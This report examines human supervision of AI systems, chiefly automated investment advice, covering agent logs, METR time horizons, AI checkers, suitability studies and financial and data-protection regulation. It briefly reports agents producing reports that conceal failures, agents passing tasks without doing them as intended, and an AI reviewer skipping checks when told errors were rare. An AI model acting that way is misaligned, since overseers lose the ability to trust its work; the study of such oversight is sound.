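Suppose the advice firm replaces its form with an agent that does everything from reading the client's emails to placing the order. Early on, the agent misreads "in two years" as "in twelve years". It bases every later step on that mistake, and in the letter it clearly explains why a growth portfolio suits someone with twelve years to wait. A supervisor would have to open the original email to find the error, because the letter and the portfolio are consistent with each other.

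The supervisor could read the agent's log instead. If a run has 50 steps and each takes two minutes to follow, checking one client's log takes 100 minutes. Checking the day's 40 clients takes 67 hours, and the three reviewers have 24 hours between them. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and mistakes occur independently, about 40 per cent of runs contain at least one mistake, though many of those mistakes will be harmless.

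Real logs are harder to check than a list of 50 steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a fast stream of reasoning, plans, calls to other software and messages between components, some of which change or disappear. The supervisor may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan. Agents can also produce reports that conceal their failures. To cope, experienced programmers take shortcuts, assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes the tests. People who have to approve step after step eventually stop paying attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue".

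This position paper draws on other people's research, and much of its evidence about agents comes from programming, where programmers have tests and a record of every change. Reviewers of investment advice or benefit claims usually have less information to work with.

The paper also proposes remedies, including showing the supervisor a finished unit of work with all its changes at once, requiring a check before any consequential step, and comparing the agent's summary with the raw log. At the advice firm, the screen could show the client's sentence about the flat next to the figure "12 years" before the order goes out. That check takes seconds, but someone has to know beforehand to display the time horizon.

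Tomašev and colleagues connect this to "span of control", the number of people one manager can effectively supervise. They think it is crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many mistakes. For human managers, the number depends on the field and the goal.

Agents can also complete increasingly long tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR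 has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take people. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, presents new results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title also describes these capabilities as harder to measure. Models continued to improve on tasks that a computer can score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than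 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An AI system with a horizon of 12 hours fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, so a firm cannot rely on it to do a day and a half of work well. The horizon for 80 per cent reliability is roughly a quarter as long, according to a calculation by Toby Ord that Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and the people timed on them lack the background that an employee would have. Scores also drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of having a program score it.

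Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents finished 46 per cent of its two- to four-hour research tasks and 35 per cent of its four- to eight-hour ones without human intervention, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate what AI can do in messy ones.

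Even at the lower figures, long tasks take hours to review. If reviewing takes a quarter as long as doing the work, as in GDPval, a task that would take a person 12 hours takes three hours to check. The best evidence that agents succeed comes from tasks that can be tested automatically, where the supervisor's judgement matters least.

### Supervising work one could not do oneself

People often supervise work they could not do themselves. A homeowner who has never laid a tile can see that the roof leaks, and a hospital manager who cannot perform surgery can see that one surgeon's patients keep coming back with infections. If checking is a different skill from doing, supervisors may not need the expertise required under premise 2, especially if they have help. Organisations can split a task into parts that are easier to judge, ask for explanations, run tests, or have a second AI look for mistakes.

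*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help for people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant fails to respond. Without help, people did worse than the AI on every requirement. When they saw its recommendations, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice. On most requirements, people and AI together did better than the AI alone. The task suits this kind of help because the reviewer can check the requirements one by one.

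*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The model nearly always got one set of factual questions right. With that set excluded, it answered 69 per cent of questions correctly, while a majority vote of the participants was correct on 50 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on only 9 per cent of questions, so a human checker could have added little.

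The researchers then took 191 questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with an explanation for each. On the questions they held back for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's own 37.7. But most of the gain came from accepting good suggestions rather than catching wrong ones, which is a supervisor's job. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

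Splitting questions into parts raised accuracy by 25 points on long texts and 10 points on factual searches, but did not improve it on deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive. A company valuation could have the same problem if each assumption looks reasonable alone but together they describe a company that could not exist. The participants came from an online panel and the model was small, so specialists with a better model might do better.

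Explanations have a weaker record. Benk and Miller's participants accepted answers on less evidence when the answers came with an explanation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that explanations can themselves be wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing projects. They generally judged the work less accurately when the researchers had planted errors in it than when it was sound.

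An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still skip checks when it is told that errors are rare. Lijo had one of Anthropic's models review short briefs with nine figures taken from company filings. The reviewer could look up each figure, and its instructions gave the cost of a lookup and of a missed error. In one test, 30 per cent of the briefs contained a planted error. When told the true rate, the reviewer missed none. When told the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 per cent of all the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed. Lijo tested a single model, but the result suggests that if a firm tells the checker that its main system is highly reliable, the checker may stop looking for errors.

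The checker may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Xu and colleagues name shared blind spots as a weakness of AI overseers, and two models trained on similar text probably have some in common. Suppose the advice firm's software makes 100 errors a year, and a second AI catches 80 per cent of the errors in a trial. If half of the real errors come from a blind spot that both systems share, the second AI will miss those 50 and catch 40 of the other 50. The trial won't reveal this if the people who planted the errors didn't think to include any from the blind spot. Buying the checker from another company may help less than giving it other evidence, because two systems that receive only the points on the client's form will both miss the flat.

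People can also adopt a system's mistakes. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI suggestions could make scientific reviewers' opinions converge, even if people still write the reviews. It calls for research on several questions, including whether reviewers would catch the AI's errors or pass them on.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, doubt that a second machine could fully replace a human supervisor. They argue that nobody can write practical judgement down as rules, and that if anyone could, engineers would probably have built it into the first machine. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier and still miss a reason not to shoot. But learned models already do many things nobody wrote rules for, so the argument does not show that they cannot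 learn judgement. METR's November results support that conclusion better, though results from later models may overturn them.

### Where a test can stand in for an expert

Premise 2 is weak where people agree on the answer and an easy test can establish it. Software can match invoices against orders and deliveries, and a clerk can sort out the exceptions. Sometimes even the test is unnecessary. The model that wrote Lijo's drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and having a second model review them cost more than twice as much as having the second model do the work alone. Lijo could tell that the review was unnecessary because he had the correct figures to compare with.

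Expertise matters most when checking a decision takes nearly as much work as making it, the outcome comes late or never, and competent people disagree. Complexity alone does not make a decision hard to check, because a long calculation may have a simple test. High stakes don't either, since a large payment to the wrong account is easy to spot if the right account number is on file.

The knowledge a supervisor needs also varies. Supervisors can often learn the rules and definitions that apply to a case in weeks of instruction, and perhaps the typical failures of a particular system too. It probably takes much longer to learn what a normal case looks like, well enough to notice a missing document or an implausible growth rate. The reviewer of the lift maker's valuation and whoever approves a strategy both need this last kind of knowledge.

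Tests also need experts, but fewer of them. METR scores its standard tasks automatically, but several people still review suspicious runs because an agent can pass without doing the task as intended. At the advice firm, one experienced adviser could write a rule that flags any comment mentioning a date earlier than the client's retirement. The rule would cover all 10,000 files, and a junior could follow up the flags. The firm would then need one person who can think of such rules and revise them when the products change, rather than the three it might otherwise need to judge every file.

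## Automated investment advice and who can check it

Investment advice is hard to check because results come late and depend heavily on luck, and competent advisers disagree about the right portfolio. A firm that automates it has to work out which checks need an expert and which need only someone who reads the client's file.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

A robo-adviser is a service that uses an algorithm to turn a client's answers into a portfolio, with little or no human advice. The invented firm runs a simple one that uses the points from the client's form to select one of three model portfolios, which are fixed mixes of funds that the firm's investment staff chose beforehand.

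After the purchase, the software keeps the mix close to its target, a task known as rebalancing. Suppose a client puts €60,000 into the growth portfolio, with €48,000 in shares and €12,000 in bonds. If the shares gain 50 per cent and the bonds stay flat, the portfolio is worth €84,000, and shares make up 86 per cent of it instead of 80. The firm's rule is to rebalance whenever the mix drifts more than five percentage points from its target. The software therefore sells €4,800 of shares and buys bonds with the money, without anyone at the firm deciding on the sale.

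With a language-model adviser, the client describes her situation in her own words, and the model replies with an allocation and its reasons. The model can consider a remark that the form would ignore. But staff have no points table to inspect, and two clients who make the same remark might get different treatment.

| Step | Rule-based robo-adviser | Language-model adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the client | Fixed form. Staff can reword or add questions, or phone the client | Free conversation. Staff can make the model ask certain questions before it advises |
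| Judging risk | Points table. Staff can read and change every weight | Often no separate score. Staff have to change one fact at a time and see how the advice moves |
| Choosing the portfolio | The score selects a model portfolio. Staff choose the funds and can approve cases | The model writes an allocation. Staff can limit the products, cap the share of risky ones or approve cases |
| After the purchase | Automatic rebalancing. Staff set the trigger and can halt trades | Nothing, unless the client asks again or staff add a rule |

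A firm can also combine the two designs. A language model could interview the client and fill in the form, including the date she needs the money, and the points table could still determine the portfolio. Staff could then read the rule behind the advice and would only have to check that the model had recorded the facts correctly.

### Willingness to take risk and capacity for loss

Suitability is the requirement that investment advice fit the client's aims, willingness to take risk and ability to bear loss. Willingness is an attitude, and the client is the authority on it. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Person, Different Advice* that ability to bear loss depends on facts such as age, income and wealth. A client can be very willing to take risk but have little ability to bear loss, or the reverse.

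A hypothetical client, a self-employed electrician aged 61, has €200,000 in savings. He will retire next year and will then need €10,000 a year from his savings on top of his pension. He has traded shares since his twenties and chooses the highest-risk answer to every question about risk. On the firm's form, he scores 22 of 40 points for how long the money can stay invested, 13 of 30 for income and reserves, and all 30 for willingness to take risk. His total of 65 is just enough for the growth portfolio.

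If shares fall by 30 per cent in the year he retires, the growth portfolio will shrink to €152,000. That will last him 15 years instead of 20, ignoring later returns and inflation. The cautious portfolio will still hold €188,000, enough for almost 19 years. Even if he takes the loss calmly, he can't make it up by working longer if his knees have given out.

The error comes from adding the points for willingness to the points for capacity. With 15 points for willingness, the client would have scored 50 and received the balanced portfolio, so his willingness to take risks made up for his small reserves. The firm could instead use capacity alone to cap the share of risky investments, and use willingness only to decide how far below the cap to stay. He could still buy more shares on his own, but the firm would not be advising him to.

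A client may also be able to take more risk than she wants to. A 30-year-old civil servant with a safe salary and no plans for her savings could wait for the market to recover after a fall, but she may hate the idea of losing money. An adviser should tell her how much caution is likely to cost her over 30 years. If she still prefers it, a cautious portfolio is suitable for her.

### Why returns cannot do the checking

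The obvious way to check advice would be to see how the investments did. Suppose a British investor's advice costs her 1 percentage point a year, compared with a benchmark portfolio of the same risk, and that her returns typically vary by 5 points a year around that benchmark. After n years, the standard error of her average shortfall, which measures how far luck is likely to have moved it, is 5/√n points. By the usual convention, a result counts as more than luck if it is at least two standard errors from zero:

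1 = 2 × 5/√n, so n = 100 years

Even after 100 years, the test would detect the bad advice only about half the time, because the measured shortfall would fall below the test's threshold by chance as often as above it. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 200 years. After ten years, about one badly advised investor in four would be ahead of the benchmark.

Over 30 years, £100,000 grows to about £432,000 at 5 per cent a year and about £324,000 at 4 per cent. Advice that lowers an investor's return from 5 to 4 per cent therefore costs her a quarter of her final wealth, and even then she could not prove the harm from her returns.

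Pooling the results of many clients helps less than the number of clients suggests. The hypothetical firm has thousands of clients but only three model portfolios. Everyone in the growth portfolio, for example, has the same good and bad years, so the firm has only three track records.

Returns can also give a false impression of whether a portfolio is suitable. If shares had risen, the client who wanted to buy a flat would have made more money in the unsuitable portfolio than in the suitable one. The client would have been happy, and the firm would have had no sign that its form was faulty.

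Checkers therefore have to look at how the advice came about. They can read fees off a price list, see how much of a portfolio is in cash, and test whether the advice changes when the client's circumstances do.

### How language models use what clients tell them

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, ran this last kind of test on language models. They made up 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied almost independently of one another. Four of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models that predicted the portfolios from the clients' details, and calculated what share of the prediction came from each detail. Squaring these shares and adding them up gives a measure of concentration:

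FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

FC is 0.2 if five details count equally and 1 if a single detail decides everything. For the amount GPT-4o put into shares, FC was 0.78, and the simpler model explained 88 per cent of the variation. In most of the models tested, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for between 57 and 88 per cent of the predictive weight, and income hardly counted. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision which should rest on many factors comes to rest on one or two. The largest GPT-5.4 model spread the weight more evenly.

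Letting the models search the web had mixed results. It cut GPT-4o's concentration by 65 per cent for cash and savings but raised it by 16 per cent for shares. It also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients.

Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client, and stated risk tolerance should count for a lot. But a model that gives little weight to income will make the same mistake with the electrician as the firm's points table did. A reviewer would struggle to see this in his file, because the letter could mention his age, pension and reserves and still recommend the portfolio that his risk tolerance alone would suggest. She would have to change his reserves, run the model again and see whether the advice changed.

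Relying heavily on one answer matters more because people don't answer consistently. Bakshi and colleagues used data on 3,712 people who answered the same four-level question about risk in the US Survey of Consumer Finances in 2007 and again in 2009. Forty-one per cent chose a different answer the second time. The researchers then gave seven recent models from five companies the details of 800 of these households, once with each answer and everything else unchanged.

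The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. For households that gave the same answer both times, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have changed their minds. But in a separate laboratory study, 171 people gave ratings some months apart, and the advice moved by a similar 11 to 18 points.

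Advice ought to respond to a client's answer, and the difficulty is to say by how much. Bakshi and colleagues borrow a formula from the theory of psychological tests:

estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer and m is the answer predicted from age, wealth and the other facts. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in answers that reflects a lasting attitude, and R² is the share that the facts predict. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is about 0.33. If the predicted answer is level 2 and the client ticks level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.3.

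By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. However, the standard assumes that a model's response when told the answer is very reliable provides the model's own benchmark for how attitude should affect advice, and that differences between the two answers are mostly noise. If the true reliability were 0.8, six of the models would still overreact, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 might not.

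When the researchers added a line warning that answers to the risk question were unreliable, most models gave steadier advice, but clients who had refused all risk were now told to hold 22 per cent in stocks instead of 4 per cent. The civil servant who hates losing money would have received advice that went against her wishes, without seeing the warning that changed it.

Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the adviser asked one question whenever an answer differed from the previous one. If the client said she had picked the wrong statement, the advice moved by 1.9 points on average instead of 33.5. If she confirmed the change, the models responded at least as strongly as before. Real clients will give vaguer replies than the scripted ones, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

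### Whether the advice beats having none

Automated advice may still be worth using, because many people have no adviser and make worse mistakes on their own. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults, a third of whom owned no shares, to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers gave the requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to 1,000 people who followed its advice every year from the age of 22.

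Nearly all the simulated people ended up owning shares, mostly through diversified funds. After about age 45, they held a smaller proportion of their money in shares, in line with economic theory. Almost all had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less. Two other models, from Google and OpenAI, gave similar results.

The details of the advice were cruder. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 per cent. After losing a job, the simulated people cut their spending by about half, even when they had ample savings to draw on. The model also seldom told people to rebalance. It advised them on where to put new money but let their existing portfolio drift with the market, even when the researchers wrote the request themselves and supplied all the figures.

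Requests written by men led to about 5 per cent more wealth at the age of 60 than requests written by women. Two thirds of the gap in recommended diversified share holdings came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third came from the model, which recommended more shares when the researchers added "I am a man" to an otherwise identical request. As in the earlier example of cautious portfolios for women, no single file would look wrong.

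In a 2024 study of real investors using older, rule-based services, Rossi and Utkus reported that robo-advice improved diversification and returns for the risk taken, especially for those who had been least diversified, according to *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Human advisers are also an imperfect standard, since they often recommend similar portfolios to clients in very different situations, according to research cited by both Choi and colleagues and Bakshi and colleagues.

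Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who followed advice exactly, which real people don't do. In Choi and colleagues' own experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two recommendations that the researchers had obtained from OpenAI models in spring 2024. One was aggressive and concentrated in a few products, while the other was conservative and more diversified. Participants could then revise their choices.

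About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. Four in five participants changed something, and nearly all of them moved towards the advice they had seen, typically about halfway. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

Following advice halfway is a poor way to filter out bad advice. Suppose software wrongly tells a client to hold 80 per cent in shares when she would otherwise have held 20. If she goes halfway, she ends up with 50, which halves the harm but doesn't catch the error. If the advice is good, going halfway loses her half the benefit.

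The participants' own adjustments may also have lost them the better balance between risk and return that one of the recommendations offered. The two recommendations differed in their Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by the variability of returns. People took on more or less risk as advised, but their final portfolios did not detectably differ in Sharpe ratio.

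The experiment does not show that clients who change automated advice do worse than clients who leave it alone, because it had no group that had to accept the recommendation unchanged. The comparison is also hard to make with records from real robo-advisers, because clients choose when to step in and often do so when markets are falling or their circumstances have changed. Still, these findings give little reason to think that a client's final say is a reliable safeguard.

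### What human review should add

A human reviewer is least useful when she second-guesses the portfolio. If she cuts a client's shares from 80 to 70 per cent of the portfolio because the market looks expensive, she will probably never learn whether she was right, because returns depend too much on chance to reveal bad advice. Her changes may just replace one source of random error with another.

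She adds more by finding out what the software doesn't know. The firm's software could flag every file in which willingness and capacity conflict, an answer has changed since last time, or a comment mentions a date. If it flagged 8 per cent of the 10,000 files, the reviewers would have to phone 800 clients, which at an hour each would take 800 of their 6,000 hours a year. A junior could make most of the calls after some training, because the main skill is asking a plain question and writing down the answer.

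Testing the system takes more knowledge, because someone has to decide which facts ought to change the advice, vary them and judge whether the response makes sense. Bakshi and colleagues' main audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost only about $98, roughly what the firm would pay for an hour and a half of a reviewer's time. But it takes an expert to know that a fall in income should matter to the electrician and hardly at all to a client with ten years' spending in the bank.

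The expert also has to decide how to handle a fault. If a firm wants to discount an unreliable answer, Bakshi and colleagues recommend using an explicit calculation before the model sees the answer, because staff can check a calculation. A warning in the prompt may also change other parts of the advice, as it did for the clients who wanted no risk.

Reviewers also need to check what the firm gains from a recommendation. Testing the system on clients' details won't show whether a fund is in the portfolio because it pays the firm well. Reviewers need access to the fees, the contracts and the reasons for choosing the funds, and enough independence to object.

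### Who answers for the advice

In the United States, who checks automated investment advice depends on whether an investment adviser or a broker provides it. Most robo-advisers are registered investment advisers, which owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They must put their clients' interests first and disclose conflicts of interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this duty. Since 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, examines brokers and applies its own suitability rule to recommendations that the regulation does not cover.

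Neither regime makes an exception for software. In a June 2024 notice, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Advisers' obligations under the 1940 Act remain unchanged "as yet", according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers*.

Under President Biden, the SEC proposed a rule that would have required firms to "eliminate or neutralize" conflicts of interest arising from their use of AI, as Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* recounts. This would have been stricter than requiring firms only to disclose conflicts to clients. The SEC withdrew the proposal under President Trump.

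Proskauer's *Risk #3* (2026), a law firm's guide for advisers, warns them not to read the withdrawal as a sign that the SEC has lost interest in AI. The SEC's examiners listed fiduciary conduct and the use of AI among their priorities for the year that ended on 30 September 2026, according to Goodwin's *2026 SEC Exam Priorities for Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). The head of the SEC's investment management division has also suggested that AI agents could one day tell small investors what is in a fund's disclosure documents, according to Jarvis's *SEC Official Floats Using AI In Adviser-Retail Investor Chats* (2026).

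The European Union's rules are more explicit about automation. Its main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires an adviser to ask about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses, aims and risk tolerance. Under the law's detailed rules, a firm that gives advice through an automated system remains fully responsible for assessing suitability. In a May 2024 statement, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, took the same position on AI and held firms' boards responsible for the systems their firms use. The EU's AI Act and data protection law impose separate duties.

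EU firms must also make sure that what clients tell them is reliable and consistent. Bakshi and colleagues point out that regulators wrote such rules with questionnaires and readable scoring tables in mind. They suggest that a suitability assessment should now report how much the advice would change if the client answered again, though they don't claim the law already requires this. The idea is a good one because it would give a supervisor a number to look at instead of a well-written letter.

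In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, on top of the suitability rules. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on these two regimes to govern AI instead of writing special rules.

Its Board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to lead a review of how advances in AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, describes five roles for a person working with AI. An operator uses it as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts alongside it, and a consultant receives its recommendations and decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer watches it act within agreed limits.

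Mills finds that the Consumer Duty is straightforward to apply to the first three roles but harder to apply when people only approve or observe. If an agent makes thousands of small changes to a customer's finances over several years, the firm may be unable to show that she understood them, and a single consent at the start may not cover them all. She might also lose money long before she notices.

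Even so, Mills considers the framework sound, and the firms he consulted asked for guidance on how to apply it rather than a different one. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists his seven recommendations to the FCA's Board, which include adapting the boundary of what the FCA regulates and building AI tools for its own supervisors. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay as they are. The law firm expects the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

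### Two cases in which people inside the firm knew

In June 2022 the SEC announced a settlement with three subsidiaries of the American broker Charles Schwab over its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab had advertised the service as free of advisory and hidden fees, and had told clients that a disciplined method determined how much of each portfolio to hold in cash. Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk.

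Schwab profited by moving the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out, and keeping the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest paid to clients. According to the SEC, Schwab did not adequately disclose this arrangement from March 2015 to November 2018. The subsidiaries agreed to pay about $52 million in repaid gains and interest, plus a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

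Clients could hardly have discovered the cost from their returns, though anyone who saw the internal analyses could have found it in an afternoon. Suppose a tenth of a portfolio sits in cash and earns 5 percentage points a year less than the investments it displaces. The client loses half a percentage point a year, and with the same variability as before, it would take about 400 years to tell that loss from bad luck.

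The second case concerns Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that relies on computer models. According to the SEC (2025), Two Sigma employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the models by March 2019, but the firm failed to address them reasonably. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* includes the firm's reply that it reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated the affected clients. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, again without admitting or denying the charges.

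Both firms had people who could find the fault, but the firms failed to fix it once it was found. In Schwab's case, fixing it would have cost the firm money. Training more experts would not have protected these clients unless someone had also given the experts the power to act. But someone still had to find the fault before anyone could fix it. If nobody at Schwab had been able to work out what the cash was costing, the clients would have lost just as much and the SEC would have had a much weaker case.

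### Chatbots that advise without being advisers

Many people now seek financial guidance outside regulated firms. Around half of adults in the US and the UK report using language models for financial guidance, according to surveys that Choukhmane and colleagues cite. Only about 9 per cent of British consumers take traditional regulated advice, according to Mills.

In the UK, a recommendation based on a person's individual circumstances normally counts as regulated advice, which a firm needs authorisation to give. Regulated firms may also offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for a group of people with something in common. A general chatbot can go further and respond to one person's salary, debts and plans. Mills warns that it may do so outside the FCA's remit, because the company behind it is not clearly carrying on a regulated activity.

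American law has a similar gap. The 1940 Act covers people in the business of advising on securities for compensation, and a company that sells a chatbot for writing emails, planning holidays and many other tasks doesn't clearly fit that description. A broker that only carries out a customer's order generally doesn't have to ask whether the order suits the customer. Someone could therefore buy a chatbot's entire suggested portfolio through a trading app without any firm checking whether it suits them.

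If the advice is bad, the customer may have nobody to hold responsible. According to Mills, about 26 per cent of British adults trust general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realise that the formal routes to redress will not apply. Consumer protection law may help in some cases, but it is uncertain how well it would work.

The FCA will review the boundary of its remit within three to six months of Mills's report, according to A&O Shearman, so by January 2027 at the latest. Bringing chatbots within the remit would give users someone to complain to. It might also lead providers to refuse any question that mentions a salary or a pension, and many of the people they turned away would not go to an adviser instead. Those people would miss a significant benefit if Choukhmane and colleagues are right about how much households could gain by following even crude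 advice.

A narrower rule could require providers to test their models as Bakshi and colleagues did, publish the results, and have the chatbot ask clients when they will need the money before it recommends any shares. Such a rule would not require a reviewer for each conversation, but the provider and the regulator would still need people who can judge whether an answer is sensible.

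## What the law asks of a human supervisor

Financial regulators hold a firm responsible for its advice whether or not a person reviews it. Other laws rely on human reviewers to help protect people, as premise 1 assumes. European data protection law gives people rights against decisions made without human involvement, and the EU's AI Act will require organisations to assign competent people to supervise certain systems.

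### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

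A bank might try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and claiming that a human had decided. Approving a system's output without considering whether it is right is known as rubber-stamping, and European regulators do not accept it as human involvement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes their 2018 guidance, which calls for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

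Rubber-stamping is hard to prove, because diligent reviewers may also agree with a system most of the time. If 1 per cent of the software's outputs were wrong, the advice firm's diligent reviewers would agree with it about 94 per cent of the time. Some guidance still treats frequent agreement as a warning sign, and the EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time. The time people spend on each file and the share of planted errors they catch are better evidence than how often they agree.

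In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered another way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan after a poor score asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of the method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

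Otherwise, the lender could have pointed to the employee who signed the refusal, and SCHUFA could have said it only supplied a number. The borrower would have had nobody to ask, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court did not say how much reliance is too much, but in this case a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

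The British test makes it harder to pass off rubber-stamping as a human decision, but the Act also makes automation easier. Organisations can automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### What the AI Act requires of designers and users

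The AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties on supervision apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The EU published the amendments on 24 July, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope.

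The first three paragraphs of Article 14 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

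The fourth paragraph lists what the supervisor must be able to do. The examples come from a hypothetical bank that scores mortgage applicants.

| Clause | The supervisor must be able to | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The manual warns that scores are unreliable for recent immigrants, and a chart shows refusals by week |
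| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The training includes real cases in which the score was wrong |
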